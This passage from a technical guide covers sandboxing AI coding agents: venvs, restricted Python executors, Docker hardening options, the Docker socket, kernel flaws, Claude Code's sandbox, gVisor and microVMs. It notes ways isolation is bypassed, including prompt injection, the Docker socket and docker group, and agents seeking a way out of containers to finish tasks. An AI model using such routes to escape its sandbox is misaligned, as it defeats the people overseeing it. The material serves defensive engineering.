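A virtual environment can be useful inside a container too. The container's base image may include tools written in Python, and a separate environment stops the agent's installations from breaking them. If the harness runs in the same container, separate environments for the harness and the project make the agent less likely to damage its harness by accident. They don't protect against deliberate interference, because both environments usually belong to the same user account.

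One should create the virtual environment inside the container instead of copying it from the main machine. According to Debian's documentation, virtual environments can't be moved or copied because the programs installed in them contain the full path to their interpreter. The link to the base Python may also point to a file that doesn't exist in the container. Sharing one `.venv` folder between the main machine and the container is also a security risk because a program on the main machine may later start an interpreter that the agent has replaced.

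A shell prompt that begins with `(.venv)` indicates only which Python packages are in use. How well an existing set-up contains an agent depends on which account the agent's processes run under, which folders they can open and which network addresses they can contact.

### Restricting Python from the inside

A virtual environment does not restrict what Python code can do. Some developers have tried to remove Python's dangerous abilities, so that a program could calculate and process text but could not open private files or start other programs. *smolagents*, a library from the AI company Hugging Face, includes a component that attempts this, called `LocalPythonExecutor`. Agents built with smolagents write their actions as Python code, so a safe way to run that code would be especially useful.

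Hugging Face's *Secure code execution* explains that the component turns the model's code into a syntax tree, a structured representation of each operation and its parts. It then carries out the operations one by one instead of passing the code to the normal Python interpreter. The code can import only modules on an allowlist, and any operation that the component does not define raises an error. A cap on the number of operations stops endless loops. In one of the guide's examples, a loop that does nothing ends with an error after a million iterations.

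Unlike venv, this restricts what the code can do, and it stops many accidents. If the model's code tries to import `os`, the module for files and processes, it gets an error message. But the restrictions and the untrusted code run in the same process, under the user's account. If the code gets past the restrictions, the kernel will let it do anything the user can.

Complete rules are hard to write because Python's modules and objects are so closely connected. For example, Hugging Face notes that `random`, a module for generating random numbers, holds a reference to `os`. An allowlist of module names is therefore not enough, and the component must also check what the code does with each permitted module. In a later post, Hugging Face said it had begun inspecting every value an operation returns, but that local execution would still never be completely safe.

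A permitted library can also do harm through normal use. In Hugging Face's example, a user allows Pillow, an image-processing library, and the model writes a loop that saves 10,000 pictures to fill up the disk. (The code as printed would overwrite one file 10,000 times, because Python would not insert the picture's number into the file name, but this is easy to fix.) The loop stays far below the cap because the cap counts the steps of the model's own program, not the work a library does in each step.

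The component has also had security holes. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-542* (2026) describes a critical one, fixed in version 1.17.0, that could let code escape the restrictions and run on the host.

Hugging Face's advice has become firmer. An early edition of *Secure code execution* said the component was not completely secure, but offered remote execution to users who wanted to be "extra cautious". By version 1.13, the guide said the only secure way to run the code was to isolate it from the local environment. The current reference, *Python code executors*, says `LocalPythonExecutor` "is not a security sandbox".

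The version 1.13 guide was still too reassuring about targeted malicious code such as the disk-filling loop. An attacker who can plant text on a web page does not need to tamper with the model, because well-known models sometimes follow such text, as the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues showed. The guide listed this method, prompt injection, as a separate way for harmful code to arise, yet it argued that targeted malicious code would require a model that someone had tampered with, which is unlikely with a well-known model from a trusted provider.

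Dower (2017), who works on Python itself, takes a similar view in *PEP 551*, a guide for administrators who deploy Python in secure settings. He advises them not to build a sandbox within the Python runtime, citing a long history of attempts with "no general success". He recommends either preventing unauthorised code from starting or running unrestricted Python inside something at least as strong as a virtual machine, which has its own kernel. An ordinary container does not meet that standard.

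Dower's proposal includes a restricted version of the interpreter, mainly to record what programs do. It blocks one common function for running shell commands but leaves another available, because the second has many legitimate uses and the system can log its use. Those records would help an administrator investigate a break-in, but they come too late to prevent the theft of a key. Dower withdrew the proposal, so it has no official standing, and its advice rests on its arguments and on the experience of projects such as smolagents.

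Python Security, a collection of notes on the interpreter's security, takes the same position. Someone who can run arbitrary Python code "basically gets a full access to the system", and Python deliberately has no internal separation of privileges. Even a string that refers to a snowman symbol by its name makes the interpreter import a module. Python Security considers the attack surface too large to defend from within, because so many features load or run code on demand, and recommends putting the interpreter inside a sandbox instead.

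PyPy, an alternative implementation of Python, has a sandboxing feature that follows this advice. The untrusted program runs in a separate process that cannot read files or use the network directly. It has to send each file or network request through a pipe, a one-way channel between processes, to an outer process that allows or refuses it. The program may contain any Python code, because safety depends on what the outer process permits.

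## What a container isolates and what it shares

A container changes what the kernel lets a program see and do. The kernel still decides whether to allow each request, whereas PyPy's sandbox hands requests to an outer process. Docker's *Running containers* describes a container as a process on the *host*, the computer it runs on. Starting a container doesn't boot a second operating system, so it is usually ready within a second or two.

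Docker creates each container from an *image*, a packaged set of files that usually contains a small Linux system and the programs a task needs. The `docker run` command sends a request to the Docker *daemon*, a background program that normally runs as root (the administrator account). The daemon has the kernel set up several kinds of limits, then starts the requested program under them.

### The kernel's four mechanisms

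A *namespace* gives a group of processes its own version of something that processes otherwise share. The mount namespace determines which files are visible to them. Inside a container, the top directory `/` holds the image's files, so a program that looks for Ada's login keys in `/home/ada/.ssh` finds no such folder. Without this namespace, file permissions would let the program open the folder if it ran under Ada's account.

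The process namespace hides the host's other processes, so a program in the container can't stop Ada's editor or read tokens from her other programs' environment variables. The network namespace gives the container its own network interfaces and its own `localhost`, the address at which a computer contacts itself. If Ada's test database listens only on the host's `localhost`, a program in the container can't reach it at that address. Two other namespaces give the container its own shared memory and computer name.

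A user namespace can map root inside the container to an unprivileged user ID outside it. Docker has supported this since version 1.10 but leaves it off by default. Without it, root in the container is also user ID 0 on the host, and only the container's other limits keep it from acting as root there.

*Control groups* limit how much memory, processor time and disk traffic a group of processes can use, and how many processes it can start. They can stop one container from making the whole computer unusable, but, as Docker points out, they don't protect data. AG2's command filter has a pattern for a command that copies itself until the computer stalls. A limit on the number of processes stops any program that does this, however it is written.

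Linux divides root's powers into *capabilities*, and a process can have some without the others. Loading code into the kernel, changing network settings, setting the clock and ignoring file permissions all need different capabilities. Docker lists 14 capabilities that a container keeps by default and 27 that it doesn't get. Root in a default container can't attach a new file system, for example, because that needs one of the 27.

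One of the 14 capabilities is `DAC_OVERRIDE`, which lets root ignore the permissions on any file visible in the container. If Ada makes one of her folders visible in the container, root there can read a key in that folder even if the key's permissions allow only her to read it.

*Seccomp* filters system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel. Docker's default profile is an allowlist that omits about 44 of more than 300 calls, and a program that tries an omitted call gets a permission error. Some of these calls would change things that no namespace separates, such as the system clock and the kernel's store of keys. Docker blocks another because it led to an old container breakout, and three more because attackers could use flaws in io_uring, the fast input and output interface they belong to, to break out. Many of the blocked calls also need a capability that the container lacks,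 so a mistake in either the allowlist or the container's set of capabilities doesn't necessarily open the call.

Docker calls this profile "moderately protective", which seems fair. It still allows more than 250 system calls, because ordinary programs need them. On systems with AppArmor or SELinux, which let administrators set rules for individual programs, a container normally gets some further restrictions.

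### What a plain `docker run` permits

Suppose Ada starts a container with `docker run -it python:3-slim bash`, and her agent repeats its two harmless actions inside it, creating `note.txt` in the home directory and connecting to `example.com`. The `python:3-slim` image is a small Linux system with Python. Microsoft's *Command Line Code Executors* lists it as the default for AutoGen's container-based executor.

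Neither Ada nor the image specifies an account, so the program runs as root, whose home directory is `/root`. The kernel creates `/root/note.txt` in a writable layer that Docker keeps for this container, and Ada's home directory doesn't change. If the agent deleted the whole home directory, as Shumer's agent did on his Mac, Ada would lose only files inside the container, most of which she could recreate from the image.

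The connection to `example.com` succeeds, as it did on the main machine, because containers can make outgoing connections by default. They connect through a virtual network, from which a program can usually reach the internet, devices on the local network, other containers on the same virtual network, and any service on the host that accepts outside connections. The default settings therefore keep a program away from Ada's files but don't stop it from sending out whatever she gives it.

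By default, Docker also passes only the environment variables she names into the container. Other computers can't connect to a server that the agent starts there unless she publishes its port. If she publishes it, she should include the address `127.0.0.1`. Otherwise, Docker warns, the port is open on all the host's network interfaces, even if she has set UFW, a common Linux firewall, to block it.

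By default, a container has no memory limit, so a program that keeps allocating memory can slow down or crash other programs on the host. The container's files also stay on disk after its main program ends. If Ada restarts the container, everything the agent changed in it is still there, including any program that a hostile package replaced. The `--rm` option deletes the container when it exits.

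Docker considers containers "by default, quite secure", especially if their processes don't run as root, but warns that the default capabilities and mounts may not isolate them completely, particularly in combination with a kernel flaw. I think default containers protect the host's files and processes quite well, but they don't do the same for the network, where they can reach nearly everything a program on the main machine can.

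### Docker Desktop on macOS and Windows

Linux containers need a Linux kernel, which macOS and Windows don't provide directly. On those systems, most Docker users install Docker Desktop, which runs containers in a Linux virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own kernel). The containers share that kernel with each other but not with macOS or Windows.

Running containers inside a virtual machine helps against kernel flaws. A program that takes over the Linux kernel controls the virtual machine and every container in it, but it needs another flaw, or access that someone has left open, to control the Mac or PC as well.

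Docker Desktop has to share folders from the main machine with its virtual machine so that containers can use them, and by default these include users' home directories. An intruder who controls the virtual machine may therefore be able to read personal files without attacking macOS or Windows. On a Mac, the user can shorten the list of shared folders in the settings.

The extra kernel doesn't restrict what the container is already allowed to do. Outgoing connections still work, and a program can still change any folder the user has made writable. The main machine is slightly easier to find, because Docker Desktop gives it the name `host.docker.internal`. A container can often use that name to contact a database that Ada thought only her computer could reach.

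### A restrictive command

Suppose a stranger has sent Ada a folder of spreadsheets, and her agent has written a program, `extract.py`, to pull out the figures. The program and the spreadsheets are in `/home/ada/inbox`. On a Linux host, this command runs the program with much less access than the default settings would give it:

```
docker run --rm \
  --network none \
  --read-only \
  --tmpfs /tmp:rw,noexec,nosuid,size=256m \
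  --cap-drop ALL \
  --security-opt no-new-privileges \
  --user 10001:10001 \
  --memory 2g --memory-swap 2g \
  --cpus 2 --pids-limit 200 \
  --mount type=bind,src=/home/ada/inbox,dst=/input,readonly \
  python:3-slim python3 /input/extract.py
```

| Option | What the program can no longer do | What may stop working |
|---|---|---|
| `--network none` | Contact anything outside the container | Downloads, package installation, tests that use web services |
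| `--read-only` | Change the programs and settings that came with the image | Software installation, programs that write logs or caches in their usual places |
| `--tmpfs` with a size and `noexec` | Store more than 256 MB of temporary files in `/tmp`, or directly start a program file there | Compiling a program in `/tmp` and running it |
| `--cap-drop ALL` | Use any of the 14 default capabilities | System package installers, images that start as root and then switch accounts |
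| `no-new-privileges` | Gain root's powers through `su` or `sudo` | Scripts that rely on those commands |
| `--user` | Act as root inside the container | Programs that expect a named account with a home directory |
| `--memory` and `--memory-swap` | Use more than 2 GB of memory | Large jobs, because the kernel kills processes at the limit |
| `--cpus` and `--pids-limit` | Use more than two processors' worth of time, or have more than 200 processes at once | Large parallel builds |
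| `--mount` with `readonly` | Change or delete the original files | Editing the files in place |

Without network access, a harness running inside this container couldn't send the conversation to the model's provider. The command suits a set-up in which the harness stays outside and sends only the generated code into the container, as AutoGen's container-based executor does. That code can still return its results by printing them.

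Any packages the program needs must already be in the image. Ada can build that image with the network on but none of her private files present, and then run it with the files present and the network off. Code in a hostile package can then read her spreadsheets only when it has no network connection to send them over. A task that needs both private files and a few websites requires filtered egress, which allows connections only to chosen destinations.

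Many programs would not work on a read-only file system without some scratch space, which `--tmpfs` provides. Files there are held in memory and disappear when the container stops. With the 256 MB limit, the loop in Hugging Face's example that saves thousands of pictures would fail instead of filling Ada's disk. The `noexec` setting stops the kernel from starting a program file in `/tmp`, but `python3 /tmp/script.py` still works, because the kernel starts the Python interpreter, which is stored elsewhere.

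Running the container under an unused account number, such as 10001, is safer than using 1000, as PythonSpeed's *Less capabilities, more security* does in its example. On many Linux computers, 1000 is the first user's account number. With user namespaces off, the kernel treats account 1000 in the container and account 1000 on the host as the same, so a process that escaped would have Ada's permissions.

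This choice has two side effects. The program can read the spreadsheets only if every account has permission to read them, although Ada's home directory can stay closed to other accounts. Also, account 10001 has no name or home directory in the image, so some programs need their home directory set to `/tmp`.

The options `--user`, `--cap-drop ALL` and `no-new-privileges` overlap. A program under an ordinary account normally starts without root's capabilities, but Linux marks certain files, such as `su`, to run with root's powers whoever starts them. PythonSpeed shows that once all capabilities are gone, even a `ping` program marked this way can't get the network access it needs. `no-new-privileges` makes the kernel ignore such marks. Using all three options takes little effort, and each still helps if someone later removes one of the others.

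If Ada sets only `--memory 2g`, the container can also use 2 GB of swap, which is disk space used in place of memory. Setting `--memory-swap` to `2g` as well prevents this. The `--ulimit nproc` option is unsuitable for limiting one container's processes because it counts all of an account's processes across containers. In an example from Docker, three containers under the same account use up a limit of three, and the fourth fails to start.

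None of these options stops a program that runs for too long, so the harness needs its own time limit. AG2's code tool has a default limit of 30 seconds.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes a design with much the same options for agents on Kubernetes, a system that manages containers across many computers. The design also identifies the image by its *digest*, a checksum of its contents. This would be sensible to add to Ada's command, because the name `python:3-slim` could refer to different files next month. The paper reports no measurements of how well the design resists attacks, so it supports these options only with the reasoning for each one.

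### Settings that give the boundary away

A single option can undo nearly all of this isolation, most obviously `--privileged`. It gives the container every capability and access to all the host's devices, and turns off the default seccomp and AppArmor profiles. Docker warns that such a container "is not a securely sandboxed process" and that programs in it can take control of the host. People sometimes add the option to get rid of a permission error. Docker recommends finding out which capability the program needs and adding only that one.

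The Docker *socket* is a special file, `/var/run/docker.sock`, through which the `docker` command sends requests to the daemon. According to Docker, mounting it in a container gives programs there full control of the host's daemon. The daemon runs as root and will start any container that a client requests, including one that can read and change every file on the host. The restrictions on the first container therefore offer little protection, because a program inside it can request a second container without them.

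Microsoft's AutoGen documentation has nevertheless called mounting the socket in the application's container "the recommended approach" for developers who want to run the AutoGen application in one container and the code that the model writes in another. The socket lets the application start the second container. The page tells readers to be careful with the local executor but doesn't give a similar warning about the socket.

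There is a reasonable case for this arrangement. The model's code runs in the second container, which doesn't need the socket. Running a Docker daemon inside the application's container, the alternative Microsoft rejects, usually requires privileged mode. If the application ran directly on the main machine, it would still need access to the same socket.

But this argument works only if the application's container never runs anything untrusted. If a developer adds a tool that runs shell commands there, or switches to the local executor because the application is "already in a container", the model's code gets control of the host's daemon. Anyone deciding what an agent may run should therefore treat any container that holds the socket as part of the main machine.

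The same applies to an agent outside a container. On Linux, administrators often add people to a group called `docker` so that they can use Docker without typing a password. Members of that group can access the socket. If the agent's separate account is in the group, the agent can start a container that mounts Ada's home directory, which defeats the separation between their accounts. Docker advises letting only trusted users control the daemon, and an agent that reads strangers' text shouldn't count as trusted.

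Docker also has a *rootless* mode, in which the daemon runs without root privileges. This protects the operating system but does less to protect personal files. If Ada runs the rootless daemon under her own account, a program that escapes from a container has her account's permissions and can read her keys. Rootless mode is therefore more useful under a separate account that owns nothing valuable.

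A bind mount makes a host folder visible in a container, and the container can change the folder's files unless the user makes the mount read-only. Mounting a broad folder therefore exposes many files even if nothing escapes the container. Docker notes that a user can mount the host's top directory, which lets the container alter the host's files without restriction. Few people would do that deliberately, but a common command mounts whichever folder the terminal is in. If Ada runs it from her home directory, the container can access her keys, photographs and shell start-up files. What to mount depends on the task, but a project folder is a much better starting point than a home directory.

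Some narrower options each remove a single limit. With `--network host`, the container uses the host's network, including services that listen only on `localhost`. With `--pid host`, programs in the container can see all of the host's processes. Developers use these options for debugging and can easily copy them from an old command into a new one.

### One kernel for every container

All the containers on a host share one kernel, which keeps a record in its own memory of each process's account, namespaces, capabilities and seccomp filter. If a flaw lets a program in one container change that memory, the program may be able to rewrite its own record, make itself root on the host and enter the other containers. The command-line options can't stop it then, although they may prevent it from reaching the flaw.

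A recent example is CVE-2026-31431, a flaw in the kernel's cryptographic interface. OSV's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026) dates its publication to 22 April and rates it 7.8 out of 10, or High. On 30 April, Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-02 Cryptographic Subsystem Privilege Escalation* (2026) warned that a user with a local account could gain root access. Red Hat rated the flaw Important, one step below Critical, and promised fixes as soon as possible. On 1 May, according to CIRCL's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026), the flaw was on a list of flaws that attackers were known to have exploited.

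Exploiting the flaw requires a local account, which any code that an agent runs already has. According to the University of Nebraska's *CVE-2026-31431*, an advisory for its computer users, the flaw also works in containers. Becoming root inside a container doesn't give an attacker control of the host, because the container's root lacks most capabilities. It still brings the attacker closer, particularly if the container has a writable mount or extra capabilities.

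The fix mostly reverses an earlier change to the kernel, and CIRCL lists 6.12.85, 6.18.22, 6.19.12 and 7.0 among the versions that have it. Rebuilding a container image doesn't update the kernel, because the image doesn't contain one. Developers have to update the host and restart it. With Docker Desktop, containers use the kernel in a virtual machine, and updates to Docker Desktop include that kernel.

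Docker also changed its default seccomp profile to block the kind of connection programs use to reach the flawed code. This protects containers even on a kernel without the fix, unless someone has turned the profile off. But Docker made this change in response to the flaw, and before then Ada's restrictive command would probably not have helped, because none of its options blocks that kind of connection.

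Docker's default settings stop some attacks of this sort in advance. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* describes another flaw, CVE-2026-72018, also rated 7.8, which an AI system from the security company XBOW found in code that human reviewers had largely overlooked. The kernel's developers fixed it in July. Exploiting it requires `NET_ADMIN`, the capability to change network settings, which Docker withholds by default. A container is exposed if its owner has added that capability or used privileged mode.

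Docker lists older kernel bugs that its default settings blocked, and some that they didn't, and argues that the settings probably work just as well against undiscovered bugs. The list is good evidence for keeping the defaults, but it can't show what share of kernel bugs they block, because Docker describes it as a far from complete sample. The defaults also didn't block CVE-2026-31431, a newer flaw, until Docker changed them.

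Some security companies dismiss containers as a security measure. Cybernews quotes Depthfirst, which sells security products, as saying that containers "are no longer a security boundary", partly because 5,976 kernel vulnerabilities had been published since the start of the year. That count makes the danger look greater than it is, because the kernel's developers assign a vulnerability number to almost any bug fix that might affect security, and many of those bugs are in drivers or features that a container can't use. Depthfirst is more convincing when it points out that Linux distributions can take a while to pass fixes on to their users, and that AI systems now help people find flaws faster.

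Even without an attacker, an agent may look for a way out to finish a task, as Anthropic's models have done. A benchmark published in 2026 tests whether language models can escape deliberately weakened containers.

How much the shared kernel matters depends on what the agent is likely to encounter. Most of the harm described so far did not require a kernel flaw. The Nx malware looked for credentials where developers keep them, and Shumer's agent deleted files it had permission to delete. A container without those credentials and files would have prevented both losses, even on an outdated kernel. An ordinary container with restrictive options and an up-to-date host therefore seems a sensible choice for routine work on other people's code.

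A container is a weaker choice when the code may come from someone willing to use a kernel exploit, or when one host runs many strangers' programs and a single escape would expose them all. Podala Narasimha argues that agents which run generated code need stronger isolation than a standard container, because one kernel vulnerability is enough for an escape. The usual alternatives are gVisor, which handles most system calls itself so that fewer reach the host's kernel, and a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel.

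## Process sandboxes, user-space kernels and virtual machines

Programs in an ordinary container or a *process sandbox* send their system calls straight to the host's kernel, whereas gVisor and virtual machines put other software in between. A process sandbox is lighter than a container. It uses operating-system rules to restrict the file and network access of one process and its children, and it doesn't need an image. Willison (2026), in *A field guide to sandboxes for AI*, recommends a guide by Luis Cardoso that sorts sandboxes similarly, by whether the code uses the host's kernel, its own kernel, or a substitute for one.

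This difference matters more as kernel flaws become cheaper to find. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026), OpenAI ran an automated search of the latest Linux kernel in October 2026. It found 948 distinct flaws that let an ordinary user become root, at an average cost of $1,279 each. The target machines ran a standard desktop system, so the count doesn't show how many of the flaws a program could use from inside a container, where seccomp and missing capabilities block access to parts of the kernel. When the search and manual analysis ended after ten days, 61 of the flaws had fixes in the main kernel.

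### Claude Code's sandboxed shell

Claude Code can run its shell commands in a process sandbox. On macOS it uses *Seatbelt*, which is part of the operating system. The kernel checks each file and network request from the command against a list of rules that Claude Code supplies. On Linux it uses *bubblewrap*, a small program that uses the same namespaces as a container. Bubblewrap gives the command access to the host's own directories instead of files from a container image, and makes most of those directories read-only. On both systems the command can still use the compilers and libraries the developer has installed.

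According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, a command in Claude Code's sandbox can by default write only to the working directory and its subfolders, but it can read nearly the whole computer. It can't contact any website at first, and Claude Code asks the user for permission when a command needs a new one.

Suppose Ada starts Claude Code in `/home/ada/project`, turns on the sandbox, and has the agent repeat its two harmless actions. The program that tries to create `note.txt` in her home directory now gets an error, even though her account owns that directory. The connection to `example.com` waits for her approval. A command that tried to delete her home directory would destroy the project but not her photographs, and a hostile package couldn't add to her shell start-up files.

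The rules also apply to every process that the command starts, whereas a command filter can't limit those processes. If the shell starts pip and pip starts a package's build script, the script has the same limits as the shell and can't remove them.

The weak point of the default rules is that they leave `~/.ssh` and `~/.aws/credentials` readable, so a hostile build script can read Ada's login keys and cloud password. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains that Codex, its coding agent, has a similar default because compilers and build tools need files from outside the project, and limiting reads to the project would break many ordinary tasks. OpenAI accepts that files containing API keys may remain readable. Codex turns off network access by default, so a command can't directly upload what it reads.

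Anthropic relies on the network rules in the same way. When it introduced the sandbox in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), it said that a compromised Claude Code "can't steal your SSH keys". Under the default rules, this is true only while the command has nowhere to send them. If Ada approves a website that accepts uploads from strangers, the keys are at risk again.

She can close the gap with a few lines in the project's settings file, `.claude/settings.json`:

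```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "filesystem": {
      "denyRead": ["~/"],
      "allowRead": ["."]
    }
  }
}
```

These settings hide her home directory from sandboxed commands, except for the project. If she put them in her personal settings file instead, the dot would refer to Claude Code's own folder and the project would stay hidden. Tools she has installed in her home directory will stop working until she adds their folders to the list. Commands also inherit her terminal's environment variables, including any tokens in them. A separate setting removes Anthropic's and cloud providers' credentials from these variables.

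### When the process sandbox is off

On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox needs bubblewrap and a second package. If either is missing, Claude Code shows a warning and, by default, runs commands without the sandbox. On Ubuntu 24.04 and later, the system's security policy also stops bubblewrap from working until an administrator changes it. Setting `failIfUnavailable` to `true` prevents Claude Code from starting when the sandbox is unavailable.

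GitLab, a code-hosting platform, runs agents inside the open-source version of Anthropic's sandbox. If the sandbox can't start, the agent runs without protection, and the only sign is a warning in the log. In version 19.6 and later, administrators can make such runs fail instead.

If the sandbox blocks a command, Claude Code may also ask to rerun it outside the sandbox, which requires the user's approval. This lets work continue when a tool is incompatible with the sandbox, but safety again depends on a reviewer who may be tired. Anthropic notes that a persuasive injected prompt or a careless click can get a command out this way. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false` removes the option, except for commands listed in advance.

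Even when Claude Code's sandbox is on, it covers only shell commands and the processes they start. The built-in tools for reading and editing files follow Claude Code's permission rules instead.

### What the 84% figure measures

The 84% fall in permission prompts comes from Anthropic's internal use. It makes the agent much more convenient, and it may indirectly improve safety if people read the remaining prompts more carefully.

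The figure measures the reduction in permission prompts, not how many attacks the sandbox stops. Claude Code runs sandboxed commands without prompting however weak the sandbox's rules are, so a sandbox that allowed everything could remove all the prompts and stop no attacks. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the number of employees or commands the figure covers, so another team might see quite a different reduction.

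A small test described in TNG Technology Consulting's *AI Insight #5* comes closer to measuring protection. In September 2026, the firm used a mock project with a `.env` file full of API keys to try six kinds of attack against four sandboxes: Claude Code's, a tool called nono and two of TNG's own. TNG had an interest in the result, but it reported that none of the four, including its own, blocked every attack. It judged each of them better than no sandbox.

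### Sandlock's design and speed

*Landlock* is a Linux kernel feature that lets a process give up access to files without administrator rights. The process can't get that access back, and its children inherit the limits. nono uses Landlock on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS. According to Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026), nono's limits last for the life of the process.

Landlock can also restrict network connections, but only by port. A rule that allows port 443 lets a program contact an attacker's server as well as `example.com`. Sandlock, the sandbox that Wang and Zheng built for agents on developers' machines, therefore combines Landlock with a supervisor, a separate process that makes decisions Landlock can't.

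When a program in Sandlock tries to connect to a server, the kernel pauses it and notifies the supervisor. The supervisor copies the address, checks the copy against an allowlist and then uses that copy to open the connection itself. If it let the kernel make the connection instead, the program might change the address after the check. Sandlock refuses a request when it can't enforce a rule safely, and it won't start on kernels older than Linux 6.12.

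Sandlock can also hold back a program's file changes until the run ends, when the user can accept or discard them. With this feature on, Shumer could have discarded his agent's deletions. Another feature splits a job into stages with different limits. One stage can read private data but has no network access, while a second can use the network but sees only what the first passes on. Wang and Zheng warn that a hostile first stage can still influence the second through the data it sends.

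They measured the overhead in 2026 on a machine with a laptop-class AMD processor and 8 GB of memory, running Linux 6.18. Starting a trivial command took about 6 milliseconds with Sandlock, including 5 added by the sandbox. Docker took about 44 times as long, or roughly a quarter of a second. A Redis database handled 75,200 write requests a second in Sandlock and 75,500 without it, a difference within measurement noise. In Docker, it ran at about 76% of the unsandboxed speed.

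The Redis test used the simplest rules, which the kernel enforces without the supervisor. When the supervisor had to approve each message, a short exchange between two programs took 55 microseconds instead of 20. That delay is trivial when a model's reply can take several seconds. But Wang and Zheng didn't time a large software build, which opens thousands of files and could slow down more if the supervisor has to handle each one.

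The start-up time saved also depends on whether the harness reuses containers. If an agent runs 30 commands a minute and the harness starts a new container for each, the user waits about eight seconds per minute, compared with about 0.2 seconds for Sandlock. If the harness keeps one container for the whole session, the start-up delay occurs only once, but each command runs alongside whatever earlier commands left behind.

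Wang and Zheng report testing Sandlock's protection with ten checks, such as trying to read a forbidden file or connect to a forbidden server, and all gave the right result. The checks show that the rules work as written, but not how well Sandlock withstands a deliberate attack. The developers call their evaluation preliminary and say Sandlock isn't meant to stop attacks that exploit kernel flaws. They recommend a microVM for running hostile code from many users on one machine.

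### gVisor

gVisor, which Google developed, runs containers without letting their programs use the host's kernel directly. It includes a program called the *Sentry* that does much of a kernel's work but runs as an ordinary process. As Docker explains, the Sentry intercepts every system call from the container and handles it with its own versions of Linux's file, memory and network functions.

If Ada's agent creates `note.txt` in a gVisor container, the Sentry receives the request, looks up the directory and checks the permissions. When it needs something that only the host can provide, such as access to a disk, it makes a system call to the host from a short permitted list. Code that tries to exploit a flaw in an obscure part of Linux will usually fail, because the Sentry either handles the request differently or doesn't support it.

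An attacker would normally have to take over gVisor's Sentry and then find a second flaw to reach the host. This moves some of the risk to gVisor instead of removing it. Pillar Security, which sells security products for AI, points out that gVisor's correctness becomes critical.

The Sentry does extra work for every system call, so programs that make many of them slow down most. In 2019, Young and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison found that simple system calls took at least 2.2 times as long as in an ordinary container, and that opening files took 216 times as long with one kind of storage. gVisor's developers have since rewritten much of the relevant code, so these figures probably overstate the current slowdown. It still matters for coding agents, because installing packages and building software involve many small files. Programs that mostly calculate should run at nearly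 the same speed. Wang and Zheng also warn that some build tools depend on details of Linux that gVisor may not reproduce.

### MicroVMs and full virtual machines

A virtual machine runs a complete guest kernel. The processor and a *hypervisor*, the software that creates and controls virtual machines, keep the guest's memory separate from the host's. When an agent in a virtual machine creates `note.txt`, the guest kernel handles the request and writes to a virtual disk. The host receives only reads and writes to that disk. As with Docker Desktop, a program that takes over the guest kernel must exploit another flaw, here in the hypervisor or virtual devices, to reach the host.

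A full virtual machine imitates most of a computer's hardware and can run almost any operating system. A *microVM* imitates little more than a processor, memory, a disk and a network connection, so it starts faster and the host exposes less code to attackers.

Fedora Magazine's *Sandbox AI coding agents with microVMs on Fedora Linux* shows how little the user's routine has to change. Podman, a container program similar to Docker, can run an ordinary container image as a microVM with one extra option:

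```
podman run --runtime=krun --rm -it fedora:44 /bin/bash
```

Fedora Magazine reports that microVMs start in hundreds of milliseconds and describes two problems. The default memory is too small for a coding agent, so the kernel may kill the agent partway through a task. The microVM also ignores the account named in the image and starts as root, so the user has to switch accounts separately.

Other published start-up times are hard to compare. Wang and Zheng list about 30 milliseconds for bubblewrap, 100 for Firecracker (Amazon's microVM software), 200 for gVisor and 300 for Docker in rootless mode, but give no test conditions for these figures. Pillar Security puts Firecracker at about 150 milliseconds on one hosting service and containers at about 90 on another. The two sources disagree about whether a microVM or a container starts faster. All of these times are short enough that someone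 who starts one sandbox per session would hardly notice them.

A virtual machine also takes up memory for as long as it runs. In 2020, Amazon's engineers reported that Firecracker itself adds less than 5 MB to each microVM. The guest kernel and the agent's programs need memory as well, and a coding agent that builds large projects may need several gigabytes. A container uses the host's memory as needed, whereas a virtual machine often keeps memory that its programs have finished with.

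Code can escape from virtual machines too. In March 2025, Broadcom fixed flaws in VMware that let an administrator of a virtual machine run code on the host, and said that attackers appeared to have already used them. Such escapes are much rarer than kernel flaws that give root access, mainly because a guest has far fewer hypervisor functions to attack than a program has kernel functions.

Limits on file and network access should come before a separate kernel, though. NVIDIA recommends virtualization, but its mandatory controls are limits on network access, writing outside the workspace and changing configuration files. A microVM with the whole home directory mounted and open network access would have prevented neither the Nx theft nor Shumer's deletions.

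### What developers had chosen by 2026

Anthropic uses three boundaries, depending on who runs the agent and where. On the chat website claude.ai, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, and its files don't persist after the session. The user's computer isn't involved, so the boundary has to protect Anthropic's systems and isolate customers from one another.

Claude Code uses a process sandbox because its users are developers, who want it to work with their own tools and can judge whether a shell command should run outside the sandbox.

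Anthropic doesn't expect the same judgement from people who use Claude Cowork for office work. Cowork therefore runs code in a full virtual machine, created with Apple's or Microsoft's hypervisor, and the code can access only the folders that Cowork shares with it. At first the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so Cowork was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the harness outside and kept the model's code inside, so that Claude could still respond and help with the problem. As a result, a program on the main machine again decides what to send into the virtual machine.

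The virtual machine also hid the programs running inside it from the software that company security teams use to monitor employees' computers, and the teams disliked this. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but admits that this is not the same as live monitoring.

Anthropic says that gVisor, seccomp and the hypervisor have been dependable, and that the part that failed was a network filter it wrote itself. This is one company's account of its own products, and it would omit any escape that nobody noticed. Still, it is a good reason to use established isolation software and to focus most testing on anything added to it.

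Even Docker chose microVMs for coding agents. It launched Docker Sandboxes in March 2026, according to *Agent Sandbox Comparison Matrix* (2026), and Docker's *Why MicroVMs* says that each agent session gets its own microVM. In September Docker added a hosted version, which also uses microVMs, according to InfoQ's *Docker Cloud Sandboxes Provide a Consistent Sandbox Abstraction across Laptop and Cloud* (2026).

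In TechTarget's *NanoClaw AI agents find a home in Docker Sandboxes*, Docker's president, Mark Cavage, argues that containers are designed to stay unchanged while they run, whereas an agent immediately tries to install packages, modify files and start databases. His argument explains why a container can be awkward for an agent, but not why it would be unsafe. An agent can still install packages in a container's writable layer.

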